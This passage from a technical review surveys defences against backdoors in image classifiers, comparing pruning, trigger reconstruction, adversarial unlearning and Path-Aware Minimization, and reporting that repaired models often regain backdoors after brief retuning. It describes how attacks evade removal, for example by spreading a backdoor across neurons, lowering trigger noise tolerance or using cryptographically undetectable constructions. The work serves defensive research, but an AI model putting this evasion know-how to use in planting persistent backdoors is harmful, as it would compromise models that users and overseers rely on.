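In one example, Min and colleagues started with a blend backdoor with a 99.92% attack success rate. The final layer had ten neurons, one per class. The method flagged two of them, including the one for the target class, and reset 1,026 weights and biases. After eight epochs of relearning, the attack success rate was 0.49% and clean accuracy had fallen from 93.47% to 90.43%.

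The table gives the average ASR on CIFAR-10 when the defender has 500 clean images. Min and colleagues tested 12 attacks on the first network, a close variant of ResNet-18, and 10 on the second.

| Defence | PreAct-ResNet18 | VGG19 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.18% | 95.51% |
| Fine-pruning | 25.41% | 30.40% |
| ANP | 13.96% | 11.36% |
| ULRL | 1.23% | 12.66% |

On VGG19, the warp trigger still had an attack success rate of 26% after ULRL, compared with 0.15% after ANP. Min and colleagues report that a higher learning rate removes the backdoors that remained on this network. But they already used different settings for different networks and datasets, and a real defender doesn't know the attack success rate, so can't use it to choose settings. ULRL also needs enough images to identify the right neurons. With only 50 or 100, it did not sufficiently weaken the warp trigger and several other subtle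 triggers.

### Four defences against fourteen triggers

Zhang and colleagues tested fine-pruning, NAD, ANP and SEAM on the same backdoored networks in 2024. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 after each defence, with the triggers ordered by their orthogonality angle at the end of training. Every ASR was above 94% before any defence.

| Trigger | Angle | Fine-pruning | NAD | ANP | SEAM |
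|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 78.8° | 1.5% | 0.9% | 3.8% | 1.5% |
| Patch fitted to the network (TrojanNN) | 75.2° | 1.9% | 8.6% | 11.9% | 0.5% |
| Varying patch (Dynamic) | 73.8° | 0.4% | 1.7% | 4.5% | 1.6% |
| Learned noise (LIRA) | 72.8° | 60.4% | 100.0% | 21.7% | 2.0% |
| Blend | 72.6° | 5.9% | 2.2% | 14.1% | 2.0% |
| Sinusoidal (SIG) | 72.2° | 79.1% | 96.5% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Different patch for each image (Input-aware) | 70.7° | 1.5% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.3% |
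| Different noise for each image (Invisible) | 70.0° | 0.0% | 1.7% | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 65.4° | 1.9% | 1.3% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| Learned filter (DFST) | 64.5° | 0.1% | 4.5% | 16.5% | 4.0% |
| Photo filter (Instagram) | 62.4° | 0.6% | 2.1% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Reflection | 61.0° | 99.9% | 99.0% | 94.3% | 27.0% |
| Composite | 43.0° | 91.3% | 93.9% | 94.9% | 52.4% |
| Patch with correct labels (CL) | not given | 3.7% | 4.4% | 18.2% | 23.0% |

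Of the four defences, only SEAM substantially weakened the reflection and composite backdoors, and it nearly eliminated the learned noise and sinusoidal ones. This is consistent with the other defences failing on those triggers because they disturbed the network too little. However, SEAM did worst of the four on the patch with correct labels.

Its result for reflection also differs from the earlier one. Zhu, Tang and colleagues reduced the attack success rate of a reflection trigger on ResNet-18 to 2.1%, but they measured it only on images from the single class their attack targeted.

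### Does the angle predict removal?

Zhang and colleagues argue that pruning and unlearning work best when the backdoor and main-task gradients are nearly orthogonal, because the defender can then separate the two tasks. Only the top and bottom rows of the table fit this explanation well.

As noted above, NAD failed on the learned-noise and sinusoidal triggers despite their large angles. The warp trigger is the opposite exception, because all four defences removed it even though its angle is only 65 degrees. The angles of the photo filter and reflection triggers differ by only 1.4 degrees, yet every defence removed the photo filter trigger and none removed the reflection trigger.

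Of the 13 triggers with a measured angle, six ended with an attack success rate (ASR) below 5% under every defence. Their angles average 70.2 degrees, close to the 69.7 average for the other seven, excluding the composite trigger. Across all 13 triggers, the correlation between angle and remaining ASR is −0.41 for NAD and −0.52 for fine-pruning. Without the composite trigger, these weaken to −0.14 and −0.24. SEAM has a stronger correlation of −0.88, but it comes almost entirely from the reflection and composite triggers, since SEAM reduced the ASR of all the others to 4% or less.

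Zhang and colleagues also expect backdoors with a low linearity score to resist some defences. That could explain the sinusoidal trigger, which scored 0.77, but not the learned noise, which scored 1.00, or the warp and photo filter triggers, which scored 0.82 and were easy to remove.

A very small angle may still be a warning sign, but only the composite trigger had one. For the other triggers, the angle is a poor predictor of whether a defence will work.

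### The same triggers on traffic signs

The ranking of triggers changes with the dataset. On German traffic signs, Zhang and colleagues got these results for the six triggers that were hardest to remove:

| Trigger | Fine-pruning | NAD | ANP | SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned noise (LIRA) | 0.3% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Sinusoidal (SIG) | 59.5% | 84.3% | 86.2% | 0.3% |
| Learned filter (DFST) | 64.9% | 77.8% | 69.4% | 0.3% |
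| Photo filter (Instagram) | 77.8% | 70.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Reflection | 74.3% | 93.0% | 92.6% | 44.8% |
| Composite | 67.1% | 59.9% | 73.4% | 59.0% |

Here, all four defences removed the learned noise, which NAD had left at 100% on CIFAR-10. The photo filter was harder to remove here than on CIFAR-10, and survived fine-pruning and NAD. ANP almost eliminated the sinusoidal trigger on CIFAR-10 but left it at 86% here. Only the reflection and composite triggers resisted all four defences on both datasets.

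Zhang and colleagues published angles for CIFAR-10 only, so we can't tell from these results whether the angle changed along with the outcome. The results do show that resistance to removal depends on more than the trigger, since the same noise or filter can produce a backdoor that is easy to remove from one network and hard to remove from another.

### Different laboratories, different results

A defence's results depend as much on the experimental set-up as on the dataset. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 attacks against 17 defences, including fine-pruning and ANP. The table compares the ASRs that remained after defence in its CIFAR-10 experiments with those in the two 2024 papers.

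| Paper and network | Defence | Patch | Blend | Warp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, ResNet-18 | Fine-pruning | 1.5% | 5.9% | 1.9% |
| Min and colleagues, PreAct-ResNet18 | Fine-pruning | 1.1% | 10.0% | 30.5% |
| Min and colleagues, VGG19 | Fine-pruning | 33.9% | 94.5% | 1.2% |
| Xu, Liu and colleagues, ResNet-18 | Fine-pruning | 71.7% | 100.0% | 4.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues, ResNet-18 | ANP | 3.8% | 14.1% | 1.7% |
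| Min and colleagues, PreAct-ResNet18 | ANP | 0.0% | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| Min and colleagues, VGG19 | ANP | 2.7% | 8.6% | 0.2% |
| Xu, Liu and colleagues, ResNet-18 | ANP | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% |

Fine-pruning either removed the blend trigger almost completely or did nothing to it. The fine-tuning step is a likely reason, since the learning rate alone can decide whether plain fine-tuning removes a blend backdoor. In Xu, Liu and colleagues' experiments, plain fine-tuning also left the blend trigger with a 99.6% attack success rate. ANP was much more consistent for these three triggers, although it lowered clean accuracy by 8 or 9 points in some of Min and colleagues' tests.

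A single paper's table therefore cannot establish which backdoors resist fine-pruning. Zhang and colleagues' patch looks like a clear example of an orthogonal, easily removed backdoor, but a year later a similar patch on the same kind of network kept an attack success rate of 72% after fine-pruning.

### Hidden in representations, visible in weights

Some attackers hide a backdoor by training the network to give triggered and clean images similar representations. Xu, Liu and colleagues found that most backdoors hidden this way are not hard to find in the network's weights.

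Researchers measured each neuron's trigger-activated change (how much the trigger alters its activations). In backdoored networks, a few neurons had much larger values than the rest. The researchers then deleted every neuron above a threshold. For each of the ten attacks they tried, including two designed to conceal the backdoor's representations, some threshold gave a low attack success rate and high accuracy on clean inputs.

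This test uses the trigger, so it shows that separate backdoor neurons exist but not that a defender could find them. It also measures activations, although the researchers describe it as an analysis of the parameter space. Defences that work without the trigger are better evidence about the weights. Sensitivity pruning (CLP) uses only the weights. FT-SAM fine-tunes the model on clean images towards a flat region of the loss, which tends to shrink unusually large weights.

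| Attack | Plain fine-tuning | FT-SAM | CLP | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 44.0% | 2.8% | 49.0% | 1.1% |
| Blend | 99.6% | 1.7% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Warp | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Concealed representations, one source class (SSDT) | 0.7% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Concealed representations, blend (Adap-Blend) | 98.7% | 22.4% | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Trigger built from target-class features (Narcissus) | 92.9% | 24.0% | 97.8% | 49.2% |

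SSDT most clearly shows that a backdoor hidden in one place can still be exposed in another. It trains the network to give triggered and normal images similar internal representations, yet every defence in the table removed it. SSDT also works only on images from chosen source classes. That restriction does not always protect a backdoor, although limiting a patch to one class made it much harder to remove in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

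Adap-Blend is a less convincing case. FT-SAM weakened it considerably, but ANP left most of it intact and CLP had no effect. Hiding its representations may also have made its weights harder to spot, or the blend may be spread over more neurons. Narcissus survived about as well by using features of the target class, as expected of an entangled backdoor.

Xu, Liu and colleagues also tested whether defenses rely on conspicuous weights to find a backdoor. They trained pairs of networks with the same trigger and, in one network of each pair, kept individual neurons from standing out. On ResNet-18, this raised the ASR after CLP from 4% to 88%, and after FT-SAM from 52% to 80%. On a newer network, InceptionNeXt, it raised the ASR after FT-SAM from 2% to 92%. CLP had no effect on that network even when the neurons stood out.

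When the backdoor was spread out in this way, deleting the neurons that responded most to the trigger also reduced clean accuracy. Even someone who knew the trigger could no longer remove the backdoor by deleting neurons without also harming the clean task.

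## Why does unlearning a reconstructed trigger often fall short?

Unlike pruning, distillation and forced forgetting, trigger reconstruction tries to supply triggered examples for training. The defender searches for a pattern that sets off the backdoor, adds it to clean images, keeps the correct labels and trains the model on the result. If the pattern matches the attacker's trigger, this training corrects the backdoor behaviour. Often the match is only partial, and sometimes the search finds a pattern unrelated to the attack.

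### Searching for the smallest pattern

Many later methods build on *Neural Cleanse* (2019), in which Wang, Yao and colleagues introduced the approach. They reasoned that images normally need a large change before a model will label them all as aeroplanes. A backdoor creates a shortcut to its target class, so the change needed for that class is no larger than the trigger.

For each class t, the defender looks for a mask m, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and a pattern p. Together they turn an image x into (1 − m) · x + m · p. The search minimises

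(loss on the altered images with label t) + λ × (sum of the mask's values)

The first term pushes the altered images towards class t, the second keeps the mask small, and the constant λ sets the balance between them. The defender repeats the optimization for every class and compares the masks. If one mask is much smaller than the rest, its class is probably the target, and the pattern found with that mask is the reconstructed trigger.

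Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the reconstructed trigger may be smaller than the true trigger or look slightly different. A network often responds to part of a trigger, and the search is designed to find the smallest part that works.

### When the pattern is only partly right

The earlier two-weight model, with one weight added, shows why this matters. Let the clean input be (1, 0, 0), with a correct score of 1, and let the weights be (1, 3, 4). The trigger sets the last two entries to 1, which adds 7 to the target class's score. If adding 2 is enough to change the label, the smallest pattern that does so sets the last entry to 0.5, because that entry has the largest weight.

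The defender now trains the model to give a score of 1 to both (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0.5). The last weight falls from 4 to 0, and the reconstructed pattern stops working. But neither training input uses the second weight, so it stays at 3. The true trigger still adds 3, which is enough to change the label. The defender would think the repair had succeeded, because the only pattern they know no longer works.

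In 2026, Zhu and colleagues proposed that complete unlearning requires a repair task that aligns with the backdoor task and is orthogonal to the main task. The repair above leaves the main task alone but aligns with only part of the backdoor. If a backdoor is entangled with the main task, the two requirements conflict, because training that aligns closely with the backdoor will also disturb the main task. This fits the poor results of Neural Cleanse against Venom, which ties triggers to the main task's neurons.

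### Repeating the search during the repair

In the three-weight example, a second search would find the remaining route to the target class, and a second repair would close it. Adversarial unlearning builds this repetition into training. In the general form that Zhu and colleagues give, the defender chooses weights that minimise

(loss on clean images) + (highest loss that an allowed change to the images can cause)

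An inner search finds the most harmful change for the current weights, and an outer step trains the model to give correct labels despite it. The search then starts again on the repaired model.

I-BAU and SAU are two versions of this method. I-BAU searches for a single change that causes errors on many images at once, and its outer step accounts for how updating the weights alters the worst such change. SAU (shared adversarial unlearning) focuses on changes that lead the original model and the partly repaired one to the same wrong label, because these are more likely to involve the backdoor. Against Venom, I-BAU did better than Neural Cleanse but still fell well short of removing the backdoor.

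The inner search cannot distinguish harmful changes that come from the backdoor from those that don't. Ordinary networks are also sensitive to small, carefully chosen changes, so much of the repair may address weaknesses that the attacker did not create. Zhu and colleagues note that plain adversarial training is often unstable and lowers clean accuracy.

Tang and colleagues describe a related dilemma. Adversarial repair widens the region around each clean image in which the label stays the same. The backdoor survives if this region stops short of the triggered images, but a region wide enough to include all of them may also include images from other classes, which the model will then misclassify.

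### Triggers that do not fit the search

A fixed mask and pattern describe patch triggers well but other triggers badly. A warping trigger moves pixels, so the change it makes depends on the image. An input-aware trigger uses a different pattern for each image, and one image's pattern may not activate the backdoor on another.

Neural Cleanse can miss a backdoor limited to one source class, such as a trigger that works only on images of cats, because it searches for a pattern that works on images from every class. The defender could search each pair of source and target classes separately, but this would take 90 searches for ten classes and 999,000 for a thousand.

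Tang and colleagues tested K-Arm, a more efficient relative of Neural Cleanse, on 200 backdoored and 200 clean models for each attack and dataset. The table shows how accurately K-Arm told them apart, compared with 50% for guessing. Trigger size, measured on CIFAR-10, is the square root of the sum of the trigger's squared pixel changes.

| Trigger | Size | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
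| Patch | 2.37 | 100% | 100% | 95.50% |
| Sinusoidal | 2.72 | 61.75% | 63.25% | 56.50% |
| Different pattern for each image | 5.96 | 80.25% | 79.75% | 75.00% |
| Composite | 17.37 | 57.25% | 60.50% | 53.75% |

The sinusoidal trigger is barely larger than the patch by this measure, but it covers the whole image, so a search that favours small masks tends to miss it. The composite trigger is about seven times the size of the patch because it mixes in a second picture.

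Allowing larger changes would not solve the problem. With no limit on size, the search could replace the whole image with a photograph of an aeroplane, which a clean model would also label an aeroplane. Tang and colleagues' definition of a backdoor excludes this case by requiring that a clean model would not give the triggered image the target label. A defender who has only the suspect model cannot check that condition.

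### Separating the main task's features first

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, start from the main task instead, because the defender has clean images and therefore knows something about it. Their method, BTI-DBF, works on the features that a network's convolutional layers pass to its final layers:

1. Give each feature a value between 0 and 1 that marks how much the main task needs it. Choose the values to minimise (loss using the marked features) − (loss using the remaining features).
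2. Train a second network, the generator, to alter clean images. It minimises (change in the marked features) − (change in the remaining features), with a limit on how much each image may change.
3. Fine-tune the suspect model to minimise (loss on clean images) + (loss on altered images with correct labels) + (distance between the features of each clean image and its altered version).

The defender can alternate between updating the generator and repairing the model. The generator can alter each image differently, so the method does not assume a fixed pattern. It also avoids a separate search for every class. Xu, Huang and colleagues plotted the features of images with an input-aware trigger and found that the reconstructions from two earlier methods, FeatureRE and Unicorn, lay far from the real triggered images.

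However, step 2 never refers to a target class. It reconstructs the trigger only if the features left over from step 1 are the ones the backdoor uses. A composite trigger consists of features that the main task needs, so step 1 should mark them as ordinary. If it does, step 2 will try to keep them unchanged, which steers the generator away from the true trigger.

Zhu and colleagues likewise say that BTI-DBF has limited ability to reconstruct triggers with low orthogonality or low linearity, and that a later repair method has the same weakness because it uses BTI-DBF to produce its triggered images.

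### Patterns that set off clean models

A search can also find a trigger in a model that has no planted backdoor. In *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2024), Tao, Cheng and colleagues examined 54 normally trained models from trusted sources and found 315 naturally occurring triggers, with at least one in every model.

One natural trigger was a patch for a VGG16 network from the official PyTorch website. It covered only 0.9% of the image but made the network give the same wrong label to 93.82% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. For comparison, a patch that an attacker had planted in a different ImageNet model covered 4.6%. Text classifiers have natural triggers too. Adding the word "tomatoes" to film reviews made one clean model misclassify 90% of them.

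If a model had both a natural trigger of 0.9% and a planted one of 4.6% for the same class, a search for the smallest pattern would tend to find the natural one. The defender would then unlearn a real weakness but leave the backdoor in place. If the two triggers led to different classes, the defender could identify the wrong target class. In a clean model, a natural trigger could cause a false alarm.

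More flexible searches have the same problem. In a clean DenseNet-161 network, Tao and colleagues found a natural trigger that varied from image to image and made the network label every cat image in the test as a bird.

One study attributes natural triggers mainly to the make-up of the training data, and partly to the network's design and training. It found that defences against planted backdoors work less well on these triggers, although retraining a model to resist them may help somewhat.

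### Why noise tolerance helps the search

Reconstruction can work despite these obstacles. *Gradient Shaping*, a 2024 paper by Zhu, Tang and colleagues, found that planted backdoors often tolerate noise better than the main task does. A network that has learned to respond to a yellow square usually responds to many imperfect yellow squares too, so the search only has to find one of them.

One study of ten attacks on CIFAR-10 measured the smallest change to each trigger that stops it working, averaged over many images. Backdoors that tolerated larger changes were easier for Neural Cleanse to detect, and this tolerance accounted for 60% of the variation in detection scores between attacks (r² = 0.60).

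The search starts from a random pattern and follows the gradient in small steps, so it can miss a backdoor that responds to only a narrow range of patterns. Suppose patterns lie along a line of length 1, and the search succeeds only if it starts inside the region where the backdoor responds. If that region has a width of 0.2, the chance that at least one of ten random starts succeeds is 89%. If the width is 0.01, the chance is about 10%. A large step can also jump over a narrow region. Zhu, Tang and colleagues prove a more general version of this for one-dimensional functions made of straight segments, but real searches involve thousands of dimensions.

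They then trained backdoors that tolerated less noise and tried four reconstruction methods. The table shows detection scores for the patch trigger on CIFAR-10 with a VGG-16 network, where 50% is no better than guessing.

| Search method | Ordinary patch | Less noise-tolerant patch |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 79.9% | 54.7% |
| Tabor | 84.0% | 56.1% |
| K-Arm | 85.3% | 60.1% |
| Pixel | 91.8% | 80.2% |

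The difference was even greater when they used the reconstructed patterns for unlearning. They fine-tuned the model on a tenth of the training data, adding the pattern to a tenth of those images while keeping the labels correct. With patterns from Tabor, this reduced the attack success rate (ASR) by 97.5 percentage points for the ordinary patch and 1.5 points for the less tolerant one.

For ordinary backdoors, unlearning a reconstructed trigger could remove almost the whole backdoor even though the reconstructed masks overlapped the true ones by only about 10% to 60%. A network that treats many variants of a trigger alike may also apply a correction for one variant to the others, which would explain this result.

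For the less tolerant backdoors, the overlap was below 20%, and the reconstructed patterns worked almost as well on clean models as on the backdoored ones. In one case, the pattern changed a clean model's labels for 42.1% of images. The searches had probably found natural triggers instead of the planted ones. Smaller search steps did not help much. Even with a learning rate of 0.0001, Neural Cleanse scored only about 55%.

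Noise tolerance seems to matter much less for defences that don't search for a trigger. For another attack on CIFAR-10, fine-pruning left an attack success rate of 81.4% with the ordinary backdoor and 83.2% with the less tolerant one. Neural attention distillation (NAD) left 79.2% and 79.6%. An attacker can lower the trigger's noise tolerance only so far, because a defender can train with added noise to disrupt a trigger that tolerates less noise than the main task.

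### When the backdoor changes the outputs only slightly

Tang and colleagues argue that guided unlearning, which relies on a reconstructed trigger, should also become less effective when the backdoor distance is small. A search looks for inputs on which a backdoored model behaves differently from a clean one. They prove a limit on that difference:

average gap in the target class's probability ≤ α × κ

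The average is over triggered images. As before, α is the backdoor distance divided by the share of images that the backdoor can affect. Ordinary images are κ times as likely to occur as their triggered versions. The result assumes a poisoning ratio of 1/κ, the lowest the theory considers. At that ratio, the limit equals the normalised distance.

For the patch, the normalised distance is close to 1, so the limit allows almost any gap. The distance is roughly 0.34 for the attack that Tang and colleagues designed to reduce it. That attack still had an ASR of 99%, because its triggered images lie near the boundary between two classes, where a small change in probability is enough to change the label. K-Arm identified the backdoored models with only 59% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

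Tang and colleagues infer that unlearning will work less well because reconstruction does, but they report no unlearning experiment for these backdoors, so their conclusion about unlearning is less certain than their conclusion about detection. A small distance also can't explain the failures with composite and input-aware triggers, which both have a normalised distance of 1.00.

### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

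Better search methods might overcome many of these problems, but cryptography suggests they can't overcome all of them. A backdoor is cryptographically undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from a clean one much better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

Goldwasser and colleagues gave the first such proofs in 2022. One covers a defender who can only query the model. It relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. If activating the backdoor requires a valid signature, finding a trigger is as hard as forging a signature. The other proof covers a defender who can inspect every weight, but it applies only to simple networks with a single layer of random features.

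Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extend the second kind of guarantee to trained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. They compare the backdoored model with clean reference models, which are copies of the original with random noise added to their weights. They prove that telling the two apart is at least as hard as sparse PCA detection, the problem of deciding whether random data vary slightly more along some hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates. Researchers believe no efficient algorithm can solve this problem when the extra variation is weak enough.

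Choudhary and colleagues also tested Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and Unicorn on nine combinations of network and dataset. On a scale from 0 (no better than guessing) to 1 (perfect detection), the detectors averaged 0.12. The backdoors had an attack success rate of at least 93% on CIFAR-10.

The guarantee depends on an unproven assumption about sparse PCA, and it describes what happens as networks grow, so it does not give an exact level of protection for a network of a given size. The backdoored models were also 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the originals. A defender can easily measure accuracy, so the guarantee can hold only if the noise lowers the reference models' accuracy by about as much, in which case the reference models are not quite equivalent to the originals.

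### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A backdoor that nobody can detect may still be removable, because further training can destroy it without the defender knowing. In Choudhary and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate, but inconsistently across networks and datasets. They conclude that researchers should put more effort into methods that neutralise a backdoor without first detecting it.

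Goldwasser and different colleagues proved in 2024 that this is possible for some classes of functions. Their guarantee depends on the true relationship between inputs and labels, which the attacker doesn't control, and not on how the attacker built the model.

The simplest example is a linear function. If f is the true function and r is a random input, then f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r). A defender who doesn't trust the model's output for x can run the model on x + r and r instead, then subtract the second output from the first. Suppose the model is wrong on 1% of ordinary inputs, and r is random enough that x + r and r each look like ordinary inputs. The chance that either output is wrong is then at most 2%, even if x contains the trigger, because adding r hides it. Repeating this with new random inputs and taking the most common result makes an error even less likely.

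The method in the 2024 proof needs no access to the model's weights, but the proof covers only labels that are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input, or that depend mainly on a few wave-like components. The correct label of a photograph is not known to have any such simple form. Adding a random image to a picture of a dog also does not produce two easier questions whose answers reveal that the picture shows a dog.

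## Does a low attack success rate mean the backdoor is gone?

A low attack success rate (ASR) shows that a repaired model no longer responds to the trigger, but the model may still be far easier to backdoor again than one that never had a backdoor. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin et al., 2024) measured this with the retuning test and found that most of the repaired models regained their backdoors within five epochs.

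### A handful of triggered images

They planted four backdoors: a patch, a blended pattern, a different noise pattern for each image, and a patch on correctly labelled images. They used ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161 on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

They repaired the models with adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), I-BAU, FT-SAM, BTI-DBF and feature-shift tuning (FST), which fine-tunes a network while pushing its final-layer weights away from their backdoored values. They then trained each repaired model for five epochs on 1,000 images, or 2,000 for Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, one to ten of these images carried the trigger and the target label. The number has to be small because ten such images, rather than five, would have planted the backdoor even in a clean model.

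Two other models went through the same retraining. One had never seen poisoned data, and the other was a backdoored model that had been repaired using the attacker's own trigger. Min, Qin and colleagues call this repair exact purification. They added the trigger to a tenth of the defender's images, kept the correct labels and fine-tuned the model for 20 epochs. No real defender could do this, because it requires knowing the trigger, but it shows how well a repair can work with perfect information.

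The table gives the ASR after retuning for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the training data poisoned. Before retuning, the ASR was below 6% in every case.

| Model | Patch | Blend | Different noise for each image | Patch with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.2% | 8.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Repaired with the true trigger | 1.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| ANP | 100.0% | 54.9% | 82.7% | 97.9% |
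| I-BAU | 100.0% | 100.0% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| FT-SAM | 100.0% | 78.9% | 72.2% | 97.9% |
| FST | 100.0% | 99.9% | 85.5% | 90.4% |
| BTI-DBF | 100.0% | 99.8% | 68.6% | 100.0% |

Averaged over the tested settings, the attack success rate recovered to about 82% after ANP and 85% after FST. After the three reported defences, it recovered to between 46% and 100% on CIFAR-100 and between 38% and 99% on Tiny ImageNet. For models that had never been poisoned, it stayed below 3% on both datasets.

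These defences do sometimes pass the test, though a low ASR before retuning doesn't indicate when. On ResNet-50, the patch's ASR returned to only 18% after I-BAU, compared with 4% for the never-poisoned model. When the attacker had poisoned 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data, the blend's ASR returned to 0.8% after ANP, below the clean model's 2.8%.

In the blend column, a single triggered image raised the never-poisoned model's ASR from 0.9% to 8.1%, above the 5% threshold some researchers use for a successful repair. A retuned model therefore needs a retuned clean model as a control, because both could exceed a fixed threshold.

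Retuning requires access to the weights, but Min, Qin and colleagues also found that small changes to triggered inputs could reactivate the backdoor in repaired models without retuning them.

### The path back to the backdoored model

To explain why the true-trigger repair held, they looked at the straight line between the backdoored weights W₀ and the repaired weights W₁:

W(t) = (1 − t) × W₀ + t × W₁

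The mixture is the backdoored model at t = 0 and the repaired model at t = 1, and the researchers measured the ASR of a series of mixtures in between. Two models are linearly mode connected for a task if every mixture of them does the task about as well as the two models themselves. The backdoored and repaired models were connected for the main task, as in Pham and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, but not for the backdoor task, because the ASR had to fall somewhere between t = 0 and t = 1.

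When the repair used the true trigger, the mixed models' attack success rate (ASR) stayed near zero until t dropped below 0.2, when more than 80% of each weight came from the backdoored model. With the other defences, the ASR had already risen above 20% at some value of t below 0.5 where the true-trigger mixtures were still at 2% or less.

Suppose the backdoor works anywhere within 3 units of the backdoored weights along this line. A repair that moves the weights 5 units reduces the ASR to zero, but retuning can restore the backdoor by moving them back only 2 units. A repair that moves the weights 15 units has the same ASR, but retuning would have to move them back 12. On the scale of t, the backdoor reappears at 0.6 in the first case and at 0.2 in the second.

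Min, Qin and colleagues conclude that ordinary defences stop too early. Once the attack success rate is low, few errors remain on the training data to push the weights further. This conclusion is plausible, but the line alone doesn't prove it, because t is a fraction of each repair's own length, not the actual distance between models, and retuning need not follow a straight line. A better test is to push a repair further along the path and see whether it lasts.

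### Path-Aware Minimization

Their own defence, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), does this. It trains on clean images together with images carrying a trigger reconstructed by BTI-DBF, all with correct labels. Each update has three steps:

1. Find the direction from the current weights W back to the backdoored weights W₀.
2. Take a temporary step of length ρ in that direction, which gives a model with more of the backdoor in it.
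3. Calculate the gradient of the loss for this temporary model, and use it to update W.

The temporary model makes mistakes that the current model no longer makes, so its gradient is larger and the repair continues after ordinary training would have stopped making progress.

On ResNet-18 with 5% poisoning, PAM left an average attack success rate of 2.2%, which rose to 4.6% after retuning. Clean accuracy fell from 94.6% to 92.7%. The average attack success rate after retuning was 5.0% on ResNet-50, 4.5% on DenseNet-161, 1.0% on CIFAR-100 and 7.5% on Tiny ImageNet. The highest individual rates were about 14%, for the noise trigger on ResNet-50 and on Tiny ImageNet.

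The length of the temporary step matters a great deal. For the blend on CIFAR-10:

| Step length ρ | Clean accuracy | ASR after repair | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.0% | 6.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.3 | 93.6% | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| 0.5 | 93.3% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 0.7 | 92.1% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| 0.9 | 92.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

The direction of the displacement also matters. The researchers combined the same reconstructed triggers with FT-SAM's method, which also computes gradients at displaced weights but displaces them towards higher loss instead of towards W₀. After retuning, the ASR was between 92% and 100% for all four triggers, so neither better training data nor a general preference for flat regions can account for PAM's results.

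Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a similar problem with an older defence, mode connectivity repair, in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*. The defence fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored model slightly, trains a curved path between the two models on clean images, and picks a model from the middle of the path. Because fine-tuning barely changes the copy's weights, the whole path can lie inside the region where the backdoor works. Against a blend attack that poisoned 5% of the CIFAR-10 training data, the chosen model still had an attack success rate of 99.0%.

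Their solution relies on the order of neurons within a layer being arbitrary. Shuffling the neurons along with their connections changes the list of weights but not the outputs. Peng and colleagues shuffle a copy of the model so that its weights are far from the original's, train a path between the two on clean images, and take a model from near the middle. Both ends contain the backdoor, but clean training does nothing to preserve it in between. A second path, back towards the original, restores accuracy, and the defender repeats the procedure three times.

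This reduced the blend's ASR to 10.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 90.1%. On ImageNet-100, with 1% of the data poisoned, the older method left the blend's ASR at 97.6% and the newer one left it at 6.4%, but accuracy fell from 84.9% to 75.9%. These ASRs were measured straight after the repair, without retuning.

### What complete unlearning requires

PAM depends on a reconstructed trigger, which may be wrong. In 2026, Zhu and colleagues began by asking more generally what any training procedure would have to do to remove a backdoor completely.

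They treat the life of the model as three tasks in a row. It learns the main task, then the backdoor task, then an unlearning task. Let f_c be the model after the first stage and f_u the model after the third. Complete unlearning, the strictest of the three standards of removal, then requires

f_u(x) = f_c(x) for every clean image x and every triggered image x

In practice a network learns the backdoor first, so this order is artificial. To justify it, Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 in both orders, mixing a few examples of the other task into each stage, and got similar accuracy and attack success rates. This supports using the order as a simplification, although networks with similar scores can have quite different weights.

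The condition for complete unlearning comes from the same straight-line approximation as the persistence theorems. Write b for the change in the weights that installed the backdoor and u for the change that the repair makes. The repaired model then differs from the clean one on image x by

f_u(x) − f_c(x) = g(x) · (b + u)

If the backdoor is orthogonal to the main task, g(x) · b is zero on clean images, so g(x) · u must be zero there too. On triggered images, u has to cancel b, and the obvious choice is u = −b. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the unlearning task must be parallel to the backdoor task but opposite in direction, and orthogonal to the main task.

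They call this a necessary condition, but the derivation shows only that it is sufficient. In the three-weight example used earlier for trigger reconstruction, the clean weights are (1, 0, 0) and the backdoored weights are (1, 3, 4), so b is (0, 3, 4). Subtracting b restores the clean model. A repair that adds (0, −7, 0) instead gives weights of (1, −4, 4). The repaired model correctly scores both the clean input (1, 0, 0) and the triggered input (1, 1, 1) as 1. But an input with half of one trigger entry, (1, 0, 0.5), scores 3 instead of 1. The repair satisfies the definition on the inputs tested but leaves a large weight that part of the trigger can still activate.

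### Why entanglement makes the two demands conflict

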